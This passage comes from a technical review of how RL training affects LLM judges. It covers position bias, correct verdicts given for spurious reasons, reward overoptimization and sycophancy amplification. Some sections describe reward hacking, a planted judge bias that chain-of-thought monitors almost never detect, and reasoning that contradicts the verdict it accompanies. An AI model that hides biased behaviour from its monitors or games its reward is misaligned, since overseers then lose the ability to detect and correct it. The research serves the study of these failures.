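The order in which a judge reads two answers is unrelated to their quality, whereas length and formatting are hard to separate from quality because a longer or tidier answer is sometimes better. Whatever habits the annotators had, a developer can shuffle the order so that the preferred answer comes first half the time, which removes any position quirk from the labels. If a judge trained on these labels still favors one position, it either had the bias before training or acquired it by accident during training.

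A classifier reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favor whichever answer comes first. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a related bias even in strong reward models, but only when the text being scored contained a list of options. A pairwise judge reads both answers in one prompt, so it can favor an answer for being first or second. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early fine-tuned judge, preferred the first answer.

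### Flips and leans

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the first position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, so its verdicts are inconsistent. Inconsistent verdicts are common in general-purpose models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found them on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

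A judge's flips show a lean, meaning a preference for one position, when most of them go the same way. The number of flips alone can't show this, because a judge that chooses at random flips on half of all pairs without favoring either position. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured flips and leans separately in more than 150,000 judgments by 15 models. The most capable models gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when given an identical prompt again, so random sampling can't explain most of their flips.

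Position bias varied by task. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the first answer) to 1 (always choosing the second), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 0.22 on DevBench, which covers software development. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.18 on MT-Bench and 0.75 on DevBench. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues test for position bias by moving the worse answer to first place. A test like this would miss a bias toward the second answer.

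Shi and colleagues also found that judges flip most when the two answers are close in quality. This is plausible, but some of the relationship comes from how they measured the quality gap. They calculated it from the judges' own verdicts and counted each flip as half a win for each side. If 40% of verdicts flip, neither side's win rate can exceed 80%, so frequent flips automatically make the gap look smaller. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing 11 judges on benchmarks of different difficulty. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench, where the answers are hard to tell apart, than on easier sets about helpfulness, long answers and summaries.

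### Why the match reward tolerates a lean

The match reward also does least to correct position bias when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose a judge can't tell which answer is better and picks the first one 90% of the time. If the order is random, the preferred answer comes first in half of these cases, so the judge's average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A judge with no position bias would also average 0.5, so the reward creates no incentive to reduce the bias.

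Supervised training on the verdict alone would correct the lean, because the average log-loss is 1.20 for the judge with the 90% lean and 0.69 for the one that splits evenly. RL should therefore preserve a bias here that supervised training removes, even though the labels did not cause it.

When the answer order is shuffled, the match reward penalizes position bias if the judge has some ability to tell which answer is better. A judge that could be right 80% of the time by reading the answers would be right only 50% of the time if it always chose the first one. RL on shuffled labels should therefore make verdicts flip less often when the answers are swapped, as the judge gets better at assessing quality, but many verdicts should still flip on the pairs it finds hard.

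A stricter reward can correct the lean on hard pairs too. Suppose the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it is right in both orders. When neither judge can tell which answer is better, one that guesses independently and evenly succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the one with the 90% lean succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The lean therefore lowers the expected reward even when the judge is only guessing.

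### Three versions of J1

Whitehouse and colleagues tested these options by training three versions of the 8-billion-parameter J1. The first was trained on each pair in a single random order, and the second on each pair in both orders. The third was also trained on both orders but was rewarded only when it judged both correctly. The table compares them with the starting model and with EvalPlanner, a judge trained with DPO on the same constructed pairs. PPE Correctness contains answers to questions with known solutions. All figures are percentages.

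| Judge | Flips, PPE Correctness | Right in both orders, PPE Correctness | JudgeBench accuracy, original order | JudgeBench accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.1 | 30.2 | 67.4 | 42.3 |
| J1, one random order | 36.7 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| J1, both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 | 63.1 | 51.4 |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both | 28.7 | 43.9 | 52.3 | 64.6 |
| EvalPlanner | 25.7 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 62.8 |

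Ordinary RL reduced flips on PPE Correctness by about 7 points, and showing the judge both orders made no further difference there. The stricter reward reduced them by another 8 points. Accuracy on a single presentation hardly changed between the last two J1 versions (59.2% and 58.4%), so the stricter reward seems to have made the judge less sensitive to order but no better at assessing quality, which fits the calculation above. Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless used the version trained on both orders with the ordinary reward for their main results. At 70 billion parameters, that version still flipped on 21.9% of pairs.

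EvalPlanner has the fewest flips in the table, but this may not mean that DPO handles position better than RL, because the accuracies imply a smaller difference. A judge that is right in exactly one order has flipped. EvalPlanner's accuracies in the two orders were 53.0% and 52.4%, and it was right in both orders on 37.3% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one on 53.0 + 52.4 − 2 × 37.3 = 30.8%. The same calculation gives 28.8% for J1 with the stricter reward. Outputs without a readable verdict probably explain why these figures differ from the table's flip rates. EvalPlanner was also right in both orders less often than J1, so more of its consistency came from repeating a wrong verdict.

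### A lean that changed direction

The JudgeBench columns show the direction of each judge's position bias, which flip rates do not. The starting model was 25 points more accurate in the original order than in the swapped one, so the better answer must be in one position more often in the benchmark's original order, and the model favored that position. After RL on single-order data, the judge was 11 points more accurate in the swapped order, so its bias had reversed. The bias also reversed under the stricter reward, but not in the version trained on both orders with the ordinary reward. In all three versions, the accuracy gap between orders was about half its original size.

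JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but a gap of 11 points is too large to come from the choice of test pairs. The labels can't explain the reversal either, because the training data favored neither position. More likely, the match reward doesn't determine which position the judge leans toward on close pairs, so small chance differences during training can change it. Repeated runs would test this, but Whitehouse and colleagues report only one run of each version.

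Other biases, such as a preference for lists, could also shift during RL on neutral labels, which is one more reason to train a control judge on balanced labels.

### Replacing flips with ties

The pointwise J1 scores each response separately, so swapping their order doesn't flip its verdict, but it can give both the same score. RL reduced these ties on PPE Correctness from 25.1% to 9.4% of pairs at 8 billion parameters. The larger version tied more often, on 13.7% of pairs.

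The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly. The best pairwise version got 43.9% right, but on a stricter test, because it had to be right in both orders. If each tie counts as half correct, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 58.4% when graded on one order at a time. Scoring answers separately made the verdicts more decisive but didn't make the judge noticeably better at recognizing quality.

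### Linking the two orders

In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to reasoning questions. They measured how often it chose the same answer in both orders of each JudgeBench pair.

| Training | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting judge | 68.9% |
| Imitation of a larger model's judgments | 62.9% |
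| DPO on a larger model's judgments | 68.3% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced overall | 73.4% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7% |
| GRPO, both orders linked | 81.1% |

GRPO improved consistency even without a special reward, as it did for J1. The prediction that supervised training would remove a lean was about training on the verdict alone, so the low figure for imitation does not necessarily contradict it. In imitation, the judge had to reproduce a whole written judgment, in which the verdict is only a few words. The run on both orders also took twice as many training steps as the one on balanced data. With equal steps and fewer samples per prompt, the run on both orders reached 76.0%.

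The linked version samples 16 judgments in each order. It compares each reward with the other rewards in the same order and also with all 32, then adds the two advantages. If a judge picks the first answer every time, it is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. The rewards then don't vary within either order, so ordinary GRPO produces no update. The comparison across all 32 gives the correct judgments an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the pair still produces an update. But the wider comparison alone left consistency at 69.4%, close to where it started, so the improvement came from combining the two.

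Whether a consistency reward works depends on details like these. Raychev and colleagues' consistency bonus had no effect because GRPO normalized the rewards for each response order separately. *FairJudge* (2026) also trains a judge with GRPO and rewards it for consistency.

### Writing-Zero

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tracked a judge's position bias during RL. They built a creative-writing judge from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training. They first fine-tuned it on judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the higher score to the first answer about 60% of the time. They kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the preference label in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, with the preferred answer first in exactly half.

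The fine-tuned judge still favored the second answer. It can't have copied this bias from the verdicts in its training examples, which were balanced, or from Claude's overall tendency to favor the first answer. The bias may have come from the base model, but Jia and colleagues don't report that model's position bias before fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO on pairs of answers in both orders. The average share of verdicts for the first answer moved to about 50%, but individual batches still swung toward the first or second answer. To reduce these swings, they reweighted the advantages of correct verdicts. If the judge chose the second answer in 60% of a batch, a correct verdict for the first answer counted 1.2 times as much as usual and a correct verdict for the second counted 0.8 times as much. This made the swings visibly smaller.

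An even split doesn't rule out position bias. A judge could favor the first answer in poems and the second in essays and still split evenly overall. In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges' position preferences did vary by task. Jia and colleagues didn't report how often verdicts flipped. They also discarded prompts on which the sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, which late in training was over 95% of prompts. This filter removes prompts on which the judge picks the same position every time. If they measured the split after filtering, the filter would have pushed it toward 50%.

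Other developers guard against position bias without reporting whether RL changes it. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a judge by RL to predict human views on privacy leaks. They presented every pair in both orders so that the judge couldn't exploit position, and when they used the judge to train other models, they averaged its scores over the two orders. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a method that needs less compute, in which each of the policy's answers to a prompt is compared with the same reference answer in a fixed order. A position bias that shifts all these scores equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

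### Labels with a deliberately skewed order

All of these judges learned from shuffled or balanced pairs, so their results show how RL affects position bias that the model already had. Testing whether RL can also teach a judge position bias from the labels would require training pairs that put the preferred answer first more often than second. No published study appears to have done this with an RL-trained judge, and there are no known reports of such a judge coming to choose the same position regardless of the answers.

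The closest experiment is on multiple-choice mathematics. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used GRPO to train models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right on about 26% of questions, close to guessing among four options. A copy trained on shuffled options chose A 33% of the time and was right on about 67%. When the correct answer in training was always A, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

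RL can therefore teach a language model a position quirk, at least when the quirk is perfectly reliable. The first stage of training may have made this easier, because the model had to give only a letter, without any reasoning. The bias was hard to remove. After 200 further steps on shuffled options, the models from two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. The experiment had no supervised comparison, so it doesn't show whether RL taught the quirk more strongly than another method would have.

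A direct test would train two judges from the same base model on the same preference pairs, one by RL and one by supervised learning on the verdict. The preferred answer would come first in, say, 65% of the pairs. Two more judges, trained in the same two ways but with balanced order, would show any position bias that doesn't come from the labels. When the first two judges can't tell a pair's answers apart, the earlier calculations predict that the supervised judge will choose the first answer about 65% of the time and the RL-trained judge almost always.

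## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

The match reward does not depend on a judge's reasons. But a generative judge writes out its reasons, so researchers can check whether training on labels alone makes them worse.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathizes and gives three tips in a bulleted list. The other calls the anxiety a physiological response involving the amygdala and advises more practice. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. In the reference explanation, the same answer is better because it is empathetic. A judge that really went by formatting would have chosen the clinical answer if that had been the one with bullet points.

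### Comparing a judge's reasons with a reference

Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens on three benchmarks: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, a set of human votes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every pair. HelpSteer3's annotators had explained their choices, so Gemini merged three human judgments into one explanation. Lai and colleagues instructed it to accept the annotators' findings as fact and, when they disagreed, to give objective errors more weight than taste. The other two benchmarks contain only labels, so Gemini received the label and had to explain why the preferred answer was better.

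Gemini then compared each judge's explanation with the reference. It picked out the factors that decided the reference judgment and checked whether the judge had named them. A judge failed if it criticized an answer's tone when the reference cited a mathematical error, or if it merely called one answer more detailed. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

S-Corr = (correct verdicts with reasons that fail) / (all correct verdicts).

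If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right but its reasons are wrong for 30 of those 75, its spurious correctness is 40%. Its verdict and reasons are both right in 45 of the 100 pairs, so what the researchers call its fidelity score is 45%.

Human annotators repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. Gemini's F1 score against their decisions was 0.90, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. That is good agreement, though the sample was small and came from a single judge.

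### Reasons after training on labels alone

Lai and colleagues then used PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO, to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges on the Skywork collection, HelpSteer3 and sets of code and mathematics pairs. One copy of each model received the ordinary match reward. Another received a reward of 1 only if its verdict matched the label and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted its reasons. The table shows each judge's spurious correctness in percent and, in the last column, the average benchmark score of a policy later trained with that judge.

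| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, labels only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, labels and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 61.7 |

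Training on labels alone raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.5%. If all the extra correct verdicts had come with bad reasons and nothing else had changed, its spurious correctness there would have reached 41.1%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from something else. The simplest explanation is that the judge gave worse reasons on pairs it already got right.

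The 8-billion-parameter judge barely changed, so label-only RL doesn't always have this effect. The smaller model may have changed less because it started with worse reasons than the larger one. After training on labels, the two were within about 3 points of each other on all three benchmarks. The match reward may support only a certain quality of reasoning, and a model that starts above that level would then drift down to it. The difference in how much the two models changed could also be due to chance, because the researchers give one figure per judge and don't estimate how much repeated runs would differ.

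Results for other judges confirm that the training method alone doesn't determine the quality of the reasons. Two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, trained from different base models, have spurious correctness of 32.9% and 50.7% on HelpSteer3, although their accuracies are only two points apart. GPT-OSS-120B, which was prompted and not trained on these labels, also scores badly, at 37.9%.

Spurious correctness can also rise without a rise in bias, because it includes correct verdicts whose reasons are vague, miss the decisive error or cite a nonexistent fault, as well as those whose reasons credit bullet points. The measure therefore can't show how much of the 14-billion-parameter judge's increase came from length, formatting or any other quirk in the labels.

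### The policies trained with these judges

To see whether the reasons matter in practice, Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy's answer to each prompt received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the fixed one always received −1, which limited how far the policy could exploit a judge's bias toward long answers. The averages in the table cover eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat. The policy averaged 53.9 before this training.

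At both sizes, the policy did about 2 points better when its judge had learned from labels and reasons rather than labels alone. However, spurious correctness doesn't explain the smaller differences between the policies trained with the untrained and label-only judges. At 14 billion parameters, the label-only judge gave much worse reasons than the untrained one, yet its policy did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). At 8 billion, the reasons were about equally good and the policy did slightly worse (57.6 against 58.1).

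The 8-billion-parameter averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Replacing the untrained judge with the label-only one raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 46.6 to 53.1, but lowered its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 64.8 to 58.3. The label-only judge had evidently learned something useful for chat.

RRM-32B, an existing RL-trained judge, and the untrained Qwen3-14B agreed with the labels about equally often on all three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3). Rewards rose steadily for the policies trained with each judge. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 59.0% on HelpSteer3 and 62.4% on PPE-Preference. This is consistent with a policy exploiting its judge's bad reasons, though the two judges also differ in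 size and training.

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 correlate at 0.947 with the policies' average performance, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. The calculation appears to use only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the published figures give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. The evidence that fidelity is a much better predictor of a policy's performance than accuracy therefore comes largely from one judge.

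### Matching human reasons one by one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, checked judges against reasons that people had written. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate, concrete points and remove vague or repeated ones. This left three to seven points per pair, 4.4 on average. They built a second test from 207 pairs of creative writing with comments from other annotators.

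One prompt asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred the second answer and made four points.

- The first answer never named the product.
- It used hashtags, which they considered unsuitable.
- It exceeded the limit of 100 characters.
- The second answer left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but its reasons were the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that gave the length as fewer than 100 characters. None of these matched any of the four human points. A larger model, o3, made the same choice after checking the length and finding that the name was missing, and its reasons matched three of the four.

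To score a judge, a language model compares its list of reasons with the human points and rates each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human point, so a single broad remark can't match them all. If S is the best total that such a pairing can reach for one example and n is the number of human points, then

rationale consistency = the average of S/n over all examples.

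Scoring with Qwen3 Plus and with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results. The best of 19 recent models reached only about 40%.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, some with the match reward and others with a combined reward. The combined reward was zero if the verdict was wrong. If the verdict was right, it depended on how many human points the judge had matched and how early in its list the matching reasons came. The formula is average precision, a measure from information retrieval:

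reward = (sum of P_k over the reasons that match) / n,

where P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match a human point. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If only its third and fourth reasons match, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21.

| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.1% | 23.9% |
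| After RL on labels alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| After RL on labels and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Label-only RL made the judge's reasons less like human ones, especially in creative writing, which was not in the training data. The combined reward reversed this. The paper describes the recovery as a rise from 25% to 37%, but 25% is the base model's score. The gain over the label-only judge was 16 points on HelpSteer3. In creative writing, the combined reward mostly prevented a loss, and the judge ended 1.4 points above the base model.

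The two judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so how often the verdicts matched the labels didn't reveal that the reasons had got worse. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the stated reasons by type of flaw. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under label-only RL and fell to 0.05% under the combined reward. Reasons based on style alone also became more common under label-only RL, which is the closest these studies come to showing that the judge paid more attention to label quirks. Under the combined reward, such reasons were about as common as before training, so rewarding good reasons prevented the increase but didn't remove the base model's attention to style.

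The combined reward also improved verdicts. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% when trained with the combined reward and 70.0% when trained with labels alone. The 30-billion-parameter judges were used to train policies. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% if its judge had been trained with the combined reward and 62.0% if its judge had been trained with labels alone. On difficult general prompts, the gap was 2 points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

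Some of these gains may come from the extra information in the human comments. An annotator who writes that an answer exceeds the limit teaches the judge more than one who only marks the other answer as better. The improvement therefore shows that training on reasons helps, but it doesn't show that the label-only judge did worse because it had learned the labels' quirks.

### Who decides which reasons are right

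A low score in either study means that a judge's reasons differ from the reference reasons, which can happen without them being wrong. For example, a reader could reasonably prefer the sympathetic answer about the presentation because its advice is more practical. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that strong models mostly agree with the reference, so there is usually a single decisive reason. GPT-5's thinking mode, for instance, has spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3. But strong models may also agree because they learned to explain themselves in similar ways.

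A particular weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the judges. Its own spurious correctness on PPE-Preference is 1.6%, the lowest of all, but its verdicts there matched the labels only 62.7% of the time. For more than a third of the pairs, then, Gemini had to justify an answer it would not have chosen, and a judge with the correct verdict passed only if its reasoning matched that justification.

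This matters most where a label comes from a quirk. Gemini was told to look first for differences in accuracy or in how well the answers followed the request, and to mention formatting only if it found nothing more important. Suppose an annotator chose a list only because it was a list. Gemini might attribute the choice to better coverage, and the check would then fail a judge that gave the annotator's real reason. If Gemini found no other difference, it would cite the formatting, and a judge that favored lists would pass.

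Human comments reduce the dependence on one model, but they also have gaps. GPT-5 split the comments under instructions to keep specific faults and remove subjective remarks, so a sincere "I liked the layout" would not have become a human point. Annotators also don't always know why they prefer an answer. Someone drawn to the longer answer may sincerely write that it is more complete.

Both studies found that training judges on labels alone can make their reasons worse, even though the studies used different reference reasons, scoring methods and RL algorithms. However, both used Qwen3 models, and one of the three models with separately reported results hardly changed.

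### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

A judge's reasons may have played no part in its decision, even if they match the reference perfectly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six prompted judges pairs of answers with false labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose a given answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by similar amounts on factual questions (32 points) and creative writing (29 points), but it mentioned the date in 57% of the factual cases and only 5% of the creative ones.

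The problem may be smaller in RL-trained judges than in these, which are older models with no training for this task. These judges also had to state their choice before giving a brief reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. RL-trained judges usually write their reasoning first, when it could still affect the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a test that also examines explanations when the verdict stays the same. They show a judge two summaries with and without labels saying whether a language model wrote them, sometimes swapping the labels. If the judge keeps its choice but changes its explanation to fit the label, the explanation can't depend only on the summaries. They found that prompted judges' explanations changed considerably in this way. The explanations changed less when the judge first had to write notes quoting the source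 and could not edit those notes before scoring.

When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward a judge only for its reasons, it learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them. They therefore multiplied the reward for reasons by the reward for correct verdicts. The combined reward favors responses that have both, but a judge could still reach the correct verdict without using the reasons it lists.

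The separation between a judge's written reasoning and its verdict could hide good judgment as well as bad. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that RL can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well an observer can monitor a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also concludes, from the institute's own pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Neither work is about judges, but a capable judge could similarly notice a factual error without mentioning it and write only that the other answer is more detailed. Both measures of judges' reasoning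 would count this as bad reasoning, although the verdict had a sound basis.

### A learned bias missing from the reasons

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately created the opposite case, a biased judge that gives respectable reasons. They used RL to train judges on pairs of answers that people had rated as equally good, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model. Each judge divided one point between the two answers. The biased judges earned the maximum reward of 1 for giving 0.9 to Gemini's answer and 0.1 to Claude's, whatever the answers contained, and 0.6 for an even split. Control judges started from the same models but earned the maximum reward for an even split.

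After 250 training steps, two of the three models clearly favored Gemini's answer every time, and the third did so in 93% of cases. The control judges never did, which rules out the base model as the source of the bias. RL training can therefore make a judge follow a planted bias almost every time. However, the conditions were ideal for learning this one, because it was perfectly consistent and the answers were equally good, so following it never meant choosing a worse answer. Real label quirks are weaker and often conflict with answer quality.

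The judges' reasoning gave almost no sign of the bias. Another model monitored this reasoning for signs that a judge was departing from its task. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitor from 0 to 1, combining how many biased judgments it caught with how rarely it flagged unbiased ones. The scores were between 0.01 and 0.04, and a stronger monitor did no better than a weaker one. The judges still discussed the quality of the answers, as instructed, before favoring Gemini.

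Their reasoning still affected the verdict. When the researchers gave it to the original, unbiased model, that model usually favored Gemini too, because the text often ended with the scores and the model copied them. Written reasoning can therefore determine the final output without stating why the judge prefers an answer.

Yan and Hewitt made the judges more open about the bias. They had a language model infer from past outputs and rewards what the reward favored, then added its description to half of the training prompts. The monitor's scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.52, but the judges remained just as biased, and the monitor also flagged correctly trained judges more often. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without any reference reasons. They report better monitoring in several kinds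 of model. For a judge, this reward might not be enough on its own, since reasoning that only states the scores also predicts the output well.

### Why the reasons can't settle the comparison

Spurious correctness and rationale consistency can't be measured for classifiers, because they don't give reasons. A classifier may prefer the sympathetic answer only because of its bullet points, and its score would be the same as if it had recognized the empathy. So the finding that 46.9% of an RL-trained judge's correct verdicts have unsatisfactory reasons doesn't show that the judge relies on quirks more than a classifier would.

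Bias tests like those described earlier work for both kinds of judge. Here, one could rewrite the sympathetic answer as a paragraph or add bullet points to the clinical one. If a judge that had praised the list still chose the same answer, the list was not decisive. Wang and colleagues tested both of their training methods on RM-Bench. On its chat questions, the combined reward raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.7% at 14 billion parameters and from 68.7% to 74.9% at 30 billion. The improvement could come from a weaker style bias or from better judgment of the content, and the published figures cannot separate the two because they are again only averages over the three groups of pairs.

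## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

RM-Bench and similar tests cover only the biases that their designers thought of. Training a policy against a judge can expose others. The policy generates many answers, and training reinforces the ones the judge scores highly, so the policy is likely to find anything the judge overvalues. Its answers also drift away from the kinds the judge was trained on, and a bias that rarely changed a verdict on those answers may matter much more on the new ones.

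The judge's scores rise whether or not the policy is improving. Most of the experiments below therefore use a gold judge, which labels the judge's training data and later scores the finished policy.

### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained classifiers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. When they optimized a policy against a classifier, the score from the gold judge rose at first and then fell, while the score from the classifier kept rising. They call this overoptimization.

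If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score under RL roughly followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a reflects the initial gain and b how quickly the judge's errors erode it. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, the peak is at 2.7, and if a is three times b, it is at 7.4. Larger classifiers had about the same a but a smaller b, so the policy could train against them for longer before it got worse.

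The fall suggests that the classifiers made systematic errors. If a classifier's score were the gold score plus ordinary, independent noise, picking answers with higher scores would still raise the average gold score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues note, however, that unusual noise could also cause a fall.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

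σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of labeled comparisons, p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and σ the spread of true rewards. With p at 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 11%. The same square-root form fitted their experiments with classifiers closely. Their labels contained no quirks, only random noise in some runs. If the labels did have a quirk, adding more of them would teach it more precisely.

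### When optimization enlarges a small tilt

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a behavior more common. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any behavior that is either present in an answer or absent, such as using lists.

Let k be the strength of optimization, which is 1 divided by the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting policy writes lists at rate p, its new rate is

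p·m_list / ( p·m_list + (1 − p)·m_other ),

where m_list is the average of e^(k × reward) over its lists and m_other is the same average over its other answers. Lists become more common exactly when m_list is larger than m_other. Under weak optimization, this simply means that lists have the higher average reward.

In the earlier example, labelers chose the list over equally good paragraphs 65.5% of the time, and the ideal classifier scored the list 0.64 points higher. If a policy starts out writing lists half the time, training with k at 1 raises its rate to 65.5%, the same as the labelers'. With k at 10, the odds of a list grow about 600-fold and the rate reaches 99.8%. A policy that started at 1% would reach 86%, while one that never wrote lists would still never write them.

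A classifier that accurately represents the labelers' preference can therefore still produce a policy that writes almost only lists. This weakens the case for preferring the classifier to an RL-trained judge, whose verdicts are close to certain. If the policy is trained with GRPO and its answers to a prompt differ only in format, the size of the score gap doesn't matter, because GRPO's normalization removes it. The size does matter when the answers also differ in quality, because a nearly certain judge then rewards a slight advantage in formatting almost as much as a large one in quality.

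Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every list scores 0.64, while nine in ten paragraph answers score 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, scores 2. Lists have the higher average, and with k at 1 their share rises from 50% to 54%. With k at 10, lists almost disappear because the few excellent paragraph answers make up nearly all of the output.

These results don't depend on how the reward was produced, so they apply to any kind of judge. Shapira and colleagues also trace the tilt to the labels, but only for classifiers trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or a similar one. In the ideal case, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons without creating a tilt. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time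 and the tenth does so 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but gets a slightly lower average score than correction.

To see how common such tilts are, the researchers tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used questions in which the user expresses a belief, usually a mistaken one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers also had a separate policy generate several answers to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the picked answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. Some of the tilt may be a preference for an encouraging tone, because the researchers used different instructions for the two sets of answers and did not control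 for length or sentiment.

### One labeler, three ways to train a judge

The experiment most directly relevant to RL-trained judges is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models in different ways to predict the scores.

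- Direct predictors learned by supervised training to output a score without any reasoning.
- RL-only judges wrote out their reasoning and learned by GRPO from the scores alone.
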